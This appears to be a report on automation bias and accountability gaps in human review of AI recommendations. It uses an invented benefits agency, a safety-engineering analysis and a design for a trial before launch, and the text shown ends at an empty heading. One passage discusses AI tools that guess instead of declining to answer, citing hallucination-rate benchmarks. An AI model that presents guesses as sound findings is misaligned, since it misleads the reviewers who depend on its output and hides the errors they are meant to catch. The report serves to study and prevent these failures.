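# Hidden risks of relying on AI recommendations: how to find misplaced trust and accountability gaps before launch

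## What goes wrong when people rely on a machine's advice

In many workplaces, people make decisions using a computer system's recommendations. A radiologist reads a scan after software has marked a suspicious patch, a bank officer sees a credit score before approving a loan, and a caseworker opens a file that starts with a chatbot's summary and suggested outcome. Organisations work this way partly because the system is often more accurate than the person, and partly because they expect the person to catch the system's mistakes. Research that began in aviation and industrial process control gives reason to doubt that expectation. People often accept wrong advice that they had the means to reject, and when this leads to harm, it can be hard to say who is accountable.

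In this report, the tool is the automated system, whether a scoring model, a chatbot or an agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own). The reviewer is the person who sees the tool's recommendation and formally makes the decision. The developer is the organisation that builds the tool, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In an invented example, a benefits agency, the deployer, buys a tool that checks payment records and flags claimants who seem to have been overpaid. A caseworker, the reviewer, looks at each recommendation and signs the decision. If she approves a mistaken finding of overpayment, the agency demands money that a family does not owe.

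### Trust, reliance and their failures

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) separates trust from reliance, two ideas that are confused in everyday speech. Trust is the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the person's behaviour in response to the advice. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence. A caseworker in the invented agency may distrust the tool and follow its advice anyway because forty files are waiting.

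People can rely on AI advice too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on people making decisions with AI advice, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance therefore requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to accept or reject it accordingly.

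Overreliance is an outcome with more than one cause. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or to take the lack of one as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking the evidence. Complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely after it has worked well for a long time. The two overlap considerably in practice, and researchers do not always distinguish them in the same way.

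An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and nobody who had control over its causes can be made to explain it, answer for it or repair it. Suppose the family in the invented case complains. The caseworker points to the tool, the agency points to the caseworker's signature, and the developer replies that its product only gives advice. Each reply is plausible on its own. The caseworker may well be blamed, making her what researchers call a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

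### Wrong cues and missing cues

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing the same monitoring job with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates worked one at a time at a simple flight simulator with four panels on its screen. In the first, they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. The second was a map of their aircraft's route, and they had to press a button at each waypoint. The third showed gauges that occasionally drifted into a red zone, which also required a button press. For half of the students, the fourth panel showed messages from an automated monitor that reported events and gave instructions for responding, while the other half worked without it. The students had 100 events to respond to over eight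 trials, each a little more than eight minutes long.

The experimenters told the students with the tool that it could miss events or give faulty directions, and that their gauges and map were always accurate, so these students knew which source to believe when the two disagreed. The tool gave no message for six events and a wrong message for another six.

These twelve events were set up to expose two kinds of error. A person makes an error of omission by missing something because the tool did not flag it, and an error of commission by following the tool's direction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In the invented agency, a caseworker makes an error of omission when she misses a real overpayment that the tool did not flag, and an error of commission when she signs a demand that the payment records in front of her do not support.

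| Average per student | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the tool did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the tool missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the tool gave a wrong direction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments were on the same screen. Only one student never followed a wrong direction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

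The overall scores in the last row matter as much as the errors. The students with the tool did better by about five events in a hundred. They gained about eleven on the ordinary events and lost about six on the twelve where the tool failed. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, since only they received the tool's wrong directions. An evaluator who looked only at total scores would have called the tool a success and had no reason to look for the errors.

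The students underestimated the tool's accuracy. It was right about 94% of the time, and their average estimate was about 81%. They still followed it into errors, which is a good reason not to treat a survey of trust as evidence about reliance. Students who agreed that the tool let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with commission errors was 0.66. About forty students answered this questionnaire, and they did so after the session, so the cause could run either way. Students who had followed the tool throughout might have been more likely to describe it that way afterwards.

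Students working for course credit have little at stake, but professional pilots did something very similar. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, yet virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

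Feeling accountable may make people more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of highly computerised aircraft through scenarios with similar traps. Making the pilots accountable as part of the experiment did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked more and were less likely to make errors. The second result came from an analysis after the fact, and careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. The study therefore does not show that an agency can make staff more careful by adding accountability to their job descriptions.

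None of these percentages transfers to a benefits office or a hospital, because the tasks were brief and artificial, and the tools gave short prompts, whereas a current chatbot would give a fluent argument. The method does transfer. The experimenters knew which recommendations were wrong and counted how often people accepted them.

### How the problem came to be understood

Bainbridge (1983) described much of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, sixteen years before the simulator results. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

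People do badly at both watching an automated system and taking over from it. Bainbridge drew on vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. Bainbridge pointed out that skills fade without use, and that operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened and they need more skill than normal. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may therefore require the greatest investment in training their operators.

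Bainbridge's sharpest argument is that an operator who monitors a computer has an impossible task. A company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot follow its decisions step by step and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The argument applies fully when the reviewer sees only the tool's output and a summary of the data used to produce it, but it has less force when the reviewer has information the tool lacks, as when a caseworker can telephone the claimant and ask.

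In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and a common cause is false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. If one reading in a thousand shows a real fault, and the alarm catches every fault but also goes off on 1% of healthy readings, it will sound about eleven times per thousand readings, and ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will ignore the real one too. Abuse is automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Designers and managers are therefore responsible for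 part of the problem before anyone starts reviewing the system's recommendations.

Lee and See then asked what good reliance would look like, given that people can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Telling people to trust automation more would worsen the first problem, and telling them to trust it less would worsen the second. Lee and See instead proposed calibration, which means matching a person's trust to what the system can actually do. Trust above that level is overtrust, which tends to lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which tends to lead to disuse.

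Trust that matches a system's average accuracy can still be misplaced, and two more of their terms explain why. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's performance produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions of the system rather than to the whole. Suppose the invented agency's tool is right in 97% of cases with a regular salary and 70% of cases with irregular earnings. A caseworker who correctly believes that the tool is right about nine times in ten overall will check the cases with irregular earnings too little, even though the tool makes errors more often there.

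### Why the danger is hidden

Suppose a caseworker in the invented agency decides 75% of cases correctly when working alone, and the tool is right in 90%. Out of 1,000 cases, she would get 750 right without the tool. If she accepts every recommendation without opening the file, she gets 900 right. Her accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, but she catches none of the tool's 100 errors.

A caseworker who accepts every recommendation gets 900 cases right, compared with 750 when she works alone, so the average claimant is better off. But the agency believes it has a tool and a human check when it has only the tool. It would get the same 900 by sending the letters automatically. Her accuracy also now depends entirely on the tool's. If a change in the benefit rules brings in cases that the tool gets right only 70% of the time, she will also get 70% of them right, which is worse than she would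 do alone, and nothing in her routine would alert anyone to the drop.

A colleague who works quite differently can have the same average accuracy as she does. Suppose he reads every file, catches 50 of the tool's errors and wrongly overturns 50 of its correct recommendations. He also scores 900. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who accept every suggestion from a highly accurate system can perform well, but they are merely complying with it, and their reliance is not appropriate. To tell the two caseworkers apart, someone has to look separately at the cases where the tool was wrong.

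An approval in the agency's records consists of a case number, a recommendation, a name and a time, so it looks the same whether the caseworker spent twenty minutes on the evidence or clicked through. Requiring more paperwork wouldn't necessarily fix this. Plants made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Similarly, caseworkers who are required to enter their reasons can copy the tool's.

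Asking reviewers what they did is not much safer. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. They may not have been lying, since a person who believes there was a fire may honestly recall the signs that would normally accompany one. After a harmful decision, an investigator may therefore find a clean record and a sincere reviewer but no good evidence that anyone checked the recommendation.

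### Where experts rank overreliance

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and may revise them after reading one another's reasons. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th by expected severity over five years, but 8th when the experts each picked the three risks that most concerned them.

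Part of the difference may arise because experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, whereas everyone could choose from the whole list of concerns. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the experts may have been weighing things the severity scale does not fully capture, which seems likely here. The top of the scale meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and people do not readily imagine many small wrong decisions, each signed off by someone, adding up to that. One panellist wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". Another thought generative AI especially risky in this respect because it is nearly accurate, so people gradually lose their suspicion and then miss the large errors.

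Neither rank applies only to reviewers who sign recommendations, because the category also included emotional dependence on chatbots and the use of AI in medical emergencies. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may also be more worried than their peers. The panel's view of responsibility is more relevant to the invented agency. For most risks, the experts rated users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable, and gave the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility spread over many parties can become an "accountability sink", in which no one holds it. One panellist argued that firms that buy AI models can ignore even effective measures against overreliance, have incentives to do so, and are responsible when they do.

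## Mapping the decision and predicting where people will over-trust

What a reviewer can do with a tool's advice depends on what she sees, how long she has and how hard it is for her to disagree. The tool's accuracy gives little idea of these conditions. An assessor can write them down before the agency signs a contract, and doing so sometimes exposes a problem that even the most careful reviewer could not fix.

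### Describing the decision

The invented benefits agency expects its tool to make 10,000 recommendations a month, each either to recover a payment or to leave it alone. Forty caseworkers each have 20 hours a month to review them, a total of 800 hours, or 4.8 minutes per case. The tool is wrong in 10% of cases, so it makes about 1,000 wrong recommendations a month, or 25 per caseworker.

The assessor begins with what the tool does to a case before anyone looks at it. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, a 2026 paper on decisions in organisations, lists the usual functions: tools rank alternatives, make forecasts, flag anomalies, summarise evidence and recommend actions, often while a person remains responsible for the result. A filter keeps some cases from the reviewer, and a summary leaves facts out of the cases she does see. A ranking changes how carefully people look. Pearson, Dror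 and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, cite research on fingerprint examiners, who accept more false matches at the top of a computer's list of candidates and miss more true ones further down. A default makes one answer less work than the other. The invented tool filters by picking the payments that caseworkers will see, summarises by condensing each file to a page, and sets a default by attaching a demand letter ready to send.

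The assessor should next check what evidence the reviewer has apart from the tool. A second document does not help if it contains the same mistake. Suppose an employer reports one month's wages twice. The tool reads the employer's return and finds an overpayment, and a caseworker who checks the finding against the same return will confirm it. A bank statement or a telephone call to the claimant could expose the error, so the assessor should ask whether the caseworker has access to either and has ever had time to use them.

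The time available means little until someone compares it with the time a proper check takes. Suppose a caseworker needs 20 minutes to compare the payment records with the bank statements and ring the claimant. The agency's 800 hours would then allow 2,400 proper checks a month and leave no time for the other 7,600 cases. If caseworkers chose the 2,400 at random, they would stop about 240 wrong recommendations and let about 760 through, even if they caught every error in the cases they checked.

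Disagreeing with the tool also takes time and carries personal risk. Suppose a caseworker can approve a recommendation with one click but needs a written reason and a supervisor's signature to overturn it. If those steps add ten minutes, each disagreement takes up time she could have spent on two other cases. She can also share the blame with the tool if she approves a wrong recommendation, but not if she overturns a correct one.

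Finally, the assessor records who suffers from each kind of error. A mistaken demand harms a family that owes nothing, while a mistaken recommendation to leave a payment alone costs the public money and may also harm the claimant, because the debt grows until somebody notices. Errors are easy to overlook when the tool makes no recommendation. The 10% error rate covers only the tool's recommendations, so it leaves out every overpayment that the tool never put forward. The agency bought the tool to look for overpayments, so it also doesn't identify families who have received too little, and nobody in the review process would see their files.

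### How a working system produces harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for tracing how a design could lead to harm. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the premise that accidents can come from interactions between parts that have all worked as specified. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Sensors on its legs, meant to detect the landing, gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. The engineers had not included this expected behaviour in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Similarly, in the invented agency, a family will still get a false demand even if the tool matches records as designed, the caseworker follows office procedure and the printer produces the letter it receives.

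The analysis has four steps and begins by identifying losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside it. For the agency, the losses are that a family goes short of money it was entitled to, and that the public loses money it was owed. The hazards are that a demand for money remains in force against someone who does not owe it, and that an overpayment continues without anyone acting on it.

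Separating the hazard from the loss is useful because the agency controls whether it makes a false demand, but not how families respond to one. The agency may withdraw the demand in time to prevent a loss, but some families will not open the letter, and others will borrow to pay it. Leveson and Thomas also advise against naming a cause in the hazard, such as "the caseworker is distracted", because an analyst who has already settled on a cause will overlook others. Each hazard can then be restated as a constraint that the design must meet: the agency must not demand money that the claimant does not owe, and if it does, it must detect the error and put it right.

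In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram in which commands run down and feedback runs up. Managers set caseloads and rules for caseworkers. Caseworkers approve or refuse recovery, and a payments system then takes the money. Every controller acts on beliefs about the process it controls, and those beliefs can be false. Leveson and Thomas call them a process model, or a mental model when the controller is a person.

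The caseworker in this diagram is a controller, and the tool's recommendation is one piece of information she receives. She has the authority to reject it, but she may not. Leveson and Thomas warn against using the lines of authority in a control structure to predict how people will behave.

To find missing feedback, the analyst works out what a person must know to carry out each responsibility and where that knowledge would come from. The caseworker is responsible for stopping demands that the evidence does not support, so she needs to know which kinds of case the tool gets wrong. She could learn this from the results of appeals. If appeals go to another department and the results never come back to her, she cannot correct her view of the tool. After six months without hearing of a mistake, she may reasonably conclude that there were hardly any.

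Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce this movement, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The university could have blamed the pilots, trained them or bought stronger pedals, but the best remedy was to change the software so that pilots got the feedback they were used to.

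The third step is to ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. An action can do this in four ways, which the table applies to the caseworker's power to recover money.

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example in the invented agency | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not take it when it is needed | She leaves a payment alone although the claimant is still receiving too much | An overpayment continues |
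| The controller takes it when it is harmful | She approves recovery from a claimant who owes nothing, or approves too large a sum | A false demand stands |
| The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | She approves recovery before the claimant's reply to a query has reached the file | A false demand stands |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | She lets deductions from a family's benefit continue after the family has repaid the debt | A false demand stands |

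The failure in the last row can happen only with an action that continues over time, such as deductions, which may run for months. It doesn't apply to approving a demand, which takes a moment.

A complete entry names the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. The context has to be what is actually true, as in "The caseworker approves recovery when the claimant owes nothing." Writing "The caseworker approves recovery when she wrongly believes that the claimant owes money" is a mistake, because it builds one explanation into the description of the event. In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes such as this belief.

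In *STPA intro*, Thomas (2020) describes such a cause for a pilot who raised an aircraft's nose at low airspeed. The pilot believed engine thrust would increase automatically to match, but the automation was in a mode where it might not, and the cockpit gave the pilot too little feedback to tell. Similarly, a caseworker may wrongly believe the tool has already removed duplicate wage reports, when its developer assumed a caseworker would spot them.

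STPA is a worst-case method, so an unsafe action stays on the list even if the design includes a safeguard against its effects. False demands therefore stay on the agency's list, even if its managers object that claimants can appeal. The right to appeal protects a family only if they read the letter, understand it and appeal in time.

Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, report that in every comparison it found everything older methods found and more. They also call the four categories provably complete, but analysts can still miss contexts. A team that has never met a claimant with three part-time jobs, for example, may not think of one. STPA also does not estimate how often an unsafe action will occur. For that, the assessor needs research on how reviewers behave.

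### Failing to look, and looking without acting

Three caseworkers might approve the same false demand for different reasons. One never opens the payment records. Another opens them, sees that they contradict the tool, and decides that the tool must have information she lacks. The third is rushing to clear 300 files by Friday.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a reviewer acts on the tool's output, or on its silence, without consulting readily available contrary evidence. The paper associates this with negligence. In the strong form, she knows of such evidence and follows the tool anyway. The paper regards this as handing her judgement over to the system, which threatens her autonomy and her duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high.

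Their example from the 2003 Iraq War is close to the strong form. Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had followed the system's automated threat classifications even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

The caseworker with 300 files may not have automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept, because the person had no real opportunity to check. They don't say when a workload becomes unreasonable, and they also list workload and time limits among the factors that affect how much bias occurs. The distinction still matters for the agency because, on the figures above, at least 7,600 cases a month get no proper check for lack of hours. If managers blame bias, they will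 probably send the caseworkers on a course, when they need to hire more caseworkers or send them fewer cases.

Weak and strong bias also call for different remedies. A caseworker who never opens the records might do so if they appeared beside the recommendation. One who has read them and still deferred to the tool would gain nothing from seeing them again. She needs a reason to trust her own evidence, such as knowing that the tool often fails on irregular earnings. The agency can only partly distinguish the two cases, because a log can show whether she opened the file but not what she concluded from it.

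### Time pressure and the form of the advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affects people doing a familiar professional task. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Each expert judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that made its own errors. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the rest.

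Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one form of DNA testing requires at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 (7%) of the 560 estimates that experts made with the AI, an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of that threshold after seeing a wrong prediction. In another 29, correct advice moved an expert from wrong to right. Advice that moved experts across the threshold was therefore harmful more often than helpful, even though their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

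The denominator of the 7% includes all the cases in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with, and this kind of error could not occur in those cases. Among the cases where a correct expert received wrong advice, the share who gave way must have been higher. However, no group repeated the task without the AI. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same figure, so some of the 38 might have gone from right to wrong anyway.

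Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors were larger under pressure, at an average of 27.8 percentage points from the truth against 19.4, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, chance could explain the gap. The evidence on reliance is firmer. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it:

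reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

Suppose an expert alone estimates 20%, the AI predicts 40% and the expert settles on 30%. Reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. If the true value is 22%, the expert has given up a right answer for a wrong one by making a compromise that looks reasonable. In the experiment, average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

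That effect is modest, and a countdown differs from a long queue of cases. Rosbach and colleagues also cite research in which people relied on automation less when time was short. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarises earlier studies more simply, saying that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance, while accountability to other people reduces it. At the agency, time pressure will probably make caseworkers rely somewhat more on the tool in the cases they examine, but the cases they have no time to examine remain the bigger problem.

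The form of the advice probably matters too. Jovchevski and colleagues report that bias tends to be greater when a tool recommends a specific action rather than only supporting the person's analysis, and when it doesn't indicate its confidence in each case. They describe a 1992 flight simulation in which a checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using an automated checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one. The invented tool recommends a specific action and attaches the letter that would carry it out.

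### Attitudes and expertise

Pearson and colleagues asked 295 people online to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance that participants believed was from either AI or other people. The experimenters had made up the guidance, and it was wrong for half of the faces.

Participants agreed with the correct guidance on about 30 of 40 faces and with the wrong guidance on about 17 of 40. By a rough comparison with earlier research, the wrong guidance accounted for only about four of those 17 errors. People in that research had no guidance and judged 67% of such faces correctly, which would mean about 13 errors on 40 faces. Correct guidance prevented about as many errors as wrong guidance added, and participants scored 66% overall, no better than people without guidance.

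The AI label made no significant difference to how often people followed the guidance. But among people with AI guidance, those who held fewer negative views of AI were worse at telling real faces from artificial ones. Pearson and colleagues found no such relation among people who thought their guidance came from humans. This is a correlation, and the participants had little at stake, since their pay did not depend on their answers. Finding a significant relation in only one group is also weaker evidence that the groups differ than comparing them directly. Even so, the result gives the agency reason to look closely at the caseworkers who are keenest on the tool, who are often the people managers choose for a pilot.

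Participants' accounts of how much they relied on the guidance were no more dependable than the pilots'. Those who said they always used the guidance agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces.

Managers often expect expertise to protect against overreliance, and Rosbach and colleagues found some support for this. They sorted the pathologists into four bands of experience, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each band. Someone with over 15 years' experience would therefore score about 0.18 lower than someone with under five, other things being equal. Only two of the 28 pathologists had under five years' experience, so there is little data on the least experienced group.

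Other findings suggest that expertise does not always protect people from over-trust. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study in which wrong AI advice made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience, although the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. They also cite a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss events that the automation had not announced. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer's markings. Experts may also trust advice too little. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 paper on face matching, cites evidence that people who regard themselves as experts can resist good advice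 because they overrate their own ability.

Experts seem no better than anyone else at noticing when something has influenced them. Requarth describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement. Familiarity with AI may not help either. In a study with law school admission questions, people who knew more about AI were more confident of their performance but judged it less accurately.

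Confidence is also a poor guide in the pathology study. The experts felt surer of their estimates with the AI's help, and the surer they felt with its help, the more they relied on it. An experienced caseworker who is certain she would notice a bad recommendation may be right, but her certainty is weak evidence that she would notice.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers can also show selective adherence, which means following a tool's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Researchers tested this by giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Participants were more inclined to go along with a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether they thought the prediction came from an algorithm or a human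 expert, and the researchers found no evidence of a general bias towards algorithms.

In these experiments, the content of the advice mattered more than its source, so automation bias may not be a uniform habit of deferring to machines. The participants judged teachers, and caseworkers who know the benefit rules might behave differently. But if caseworkers behave the same way, human review will be weakest for people who already face negative stereotypes.

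Averages would hide this. Suppose the invented tool makes 100 false demands on claimants from a minority and 100 on other claimants, so that the tool treats both groups alike. Caseworkers then overturn 30 of the false demands on the minority and 60 of the others. They have caught 45% overall, which may look respectable, but 70 minority claimants still face false demands, compared with 40 others. The review created that disparity, and an audit of the tool alone would miss it. The assessor should therefore list the groups about whom the tool's findings would seem unsurprising, and plan to count errors separately for each.

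### When the tool does not know

Over-trust depends on the tool's behaviour as well as on the reviewer and her work, particularly when the tool lacks the information to answer. If it guesses instead of flagging that it can't answer, the reviewer gets a wrong answer that looks like its right ones, and no sign that she is needed.

Tools differ enormously in this respect. In its benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis asks language models factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. The firm takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. It calls this share the hallucination rate. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, as the firm reported that November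 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

These rates do not measure how often a model is wrong overall, because they leave out the questions it answered correctly. Suppose one hypothetical tool answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses at 59% of the other 20, so about 12 of its 92 answers are wrong. Another answers only 50 correctly and guesses at 4% of the rest, so it gives two wrong answers and passes 48 questions back. With the first tool, the reviewer has to find about 12 errors without any clue to where they are. The second gives her far more work, but she knows which 48 questions need it. A low rate doesn't mean a model knows much, either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates on the benchmark, at 8%.

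Factual questions are very different from benefit decisions, so a deployer should not apply either percentage to its own tool. The invented tool may not be a language model. A scoring model raises a similar concern, because it will usually return a score for any file it receives, including one unlike anything in its training data. The assessor can ask the developer whether the tool ever declines to make a recommendation, on what grounds, and what the caseworker then sees. If a file with missing wage records gets the same drafted letter as a complete one, nothing alerts the caseworker to the difference.

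### The agency's completed table

The assessor can now fill in a table for the invented agency. The last column, which lists the evidence for each prediction, is as important as the others because some predictions rest on experiments and some on little more than common sense.

| Condition | What the assessor finds | Prediction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4.8 minutes a case; a proper check takes 20 | Most errors pass without a proper check | Arithmetic, given the 20-minute estimate |
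| Time pressure in the cases examined | Long queues every month | Caseworkers lean somewhat more on the tool | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Form of the advice | A specific action with the letter attached | More overreliance | Experiments, mainly in aviation |
| Independent evidence | Bank statements and telephone calls, seldom used | Errors in employers' returns survive the check | Reasoning from the design |
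| Cost of an override | Ten extra minutes and a supervisor's signature | Caseworkers approve doubtful cases | Reasoning from incentives |
| Feedback | Results of appeals go to another department | Caseworkers overestimate the tool | Reasoning from the control structure |
| Attitudes to AI | Enthusiasts volunteered for the pilot | Weaker detection of errors | One correlation, in a low-stakes task |
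| Expertise | Most caseworkers have long service | Uncertain; may bring over- or underreliance | Conflicting studies |
| Stereotypes | Some false findings would seem unsurprising | Uneven checking between groups | Experiments on judgements of teachers |
| Missing knowledge | The tool never declines to make a recommendation | Guesses look like sound findings | Design, plus benchmarks of other tools |
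| Silence | Nobody reviews payments that the tool passes over | Missed overpayments and underpayments stay hidden | Reasoning from the design |

An assessor can use such a table to decide what to fix immediately and what to test most thoroughly. The agency can see without an experiment that 4.8 minutes is too short for a 20-minute check, so it can fix that immediately. The row on stereotypes describes something that may happen among these caseworkers, and the agency should test for it before anyone concludes that they discriminate.

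The rows can't be combined into an error rate because the studies measured different things. Rosbach and colleagues measured a shift towards the AI's estimate, while Pearson and colleagues measured how well people distinguished faces. The conditions also affect one another. A caseworker's scepticism makes little difference if she has no time to act on it, and a burdensome override procedure will hardly matter to someone who never finds an error. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* adds that the type of task and the level of automation help determine whether people follow a tool too much or too little, so even the direction of an effect may differ between a flight deck and a benefits office.

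Two offices could therefore fill in identical tables even if one caught 200 of its 1,000 wrong recommendations and the other caught only 20. Only a test with known errors, like the one Skitka and colleagues ran, would reveal the difference.

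## Measuring overreliance in a trial before launch

The hypothetical agency runs its test on old files, so no family will receive a letter because of a mistake in the test. Each of the 40 caseworkers gets 50 files. For each file, she first records whether she would recover money or leave the payment alone, then sees the tool's recommendation and makes a final decision. The recommendation is right in 40 of her files and wrong in the other 10.

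The trial produces 2,000 decisions. The caseworkers' first judgements are right in 1,500 of them (75%), the tool is right in 1,600 (80%), and the final decisions are right in 1,640 (82%). The caseworkers do better with the tool than without it, and slightly better than the tool would do alone. These results don't prove that the human check works, because the caseworkers reach the right answer in only 120 of the 400 cases where the tool is wrong.

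### What trust and agreement leave out

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Asking caseworkers how much they trust the tool may therefore not show how much they rely on it, though it would be far cheaper than a trial.

A questionnaire about trust can also miss a change in behaviour. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system. Half also saw highlighting on the words that most influenced the system. When people first answered wrongly and then received correct advice, they switched to it 39% of the time with the highlighting and 30% without, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Average trust on a seven-point scale barely differed,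 at 4.40 with the highlighting and 4.45 without. People who trusted the system more took more of its advice, both right and wrong, but the relationship was weak.

Agreement rates are easy to calculate from office records, but the same rate can occur with very good or very bad decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a tool that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who accepts seven of its ten recommendations. If she accepts the seven right ones and rejects the three wrong ones, she gets every case right. If she accepts all three wrong ones and rejects three right ones, she gets only four cases right.

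In the agency's trial, the final decision matched the recommendation in 1,800 of the 2,000 cases, an agreement rate of 90%. In 1,300 of those cases, the caseworker had already reached the same answer on her own. A stricter measure is how often caseworkers switched to the tool's answer after first disagreeing with it. They switched in 500 of 700 cases, or 71%. The switch rate alone doesn't measure overreliance either, because 320 of the switches corrected a mistake and 180 introduced one.

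### Eight possible outcomes

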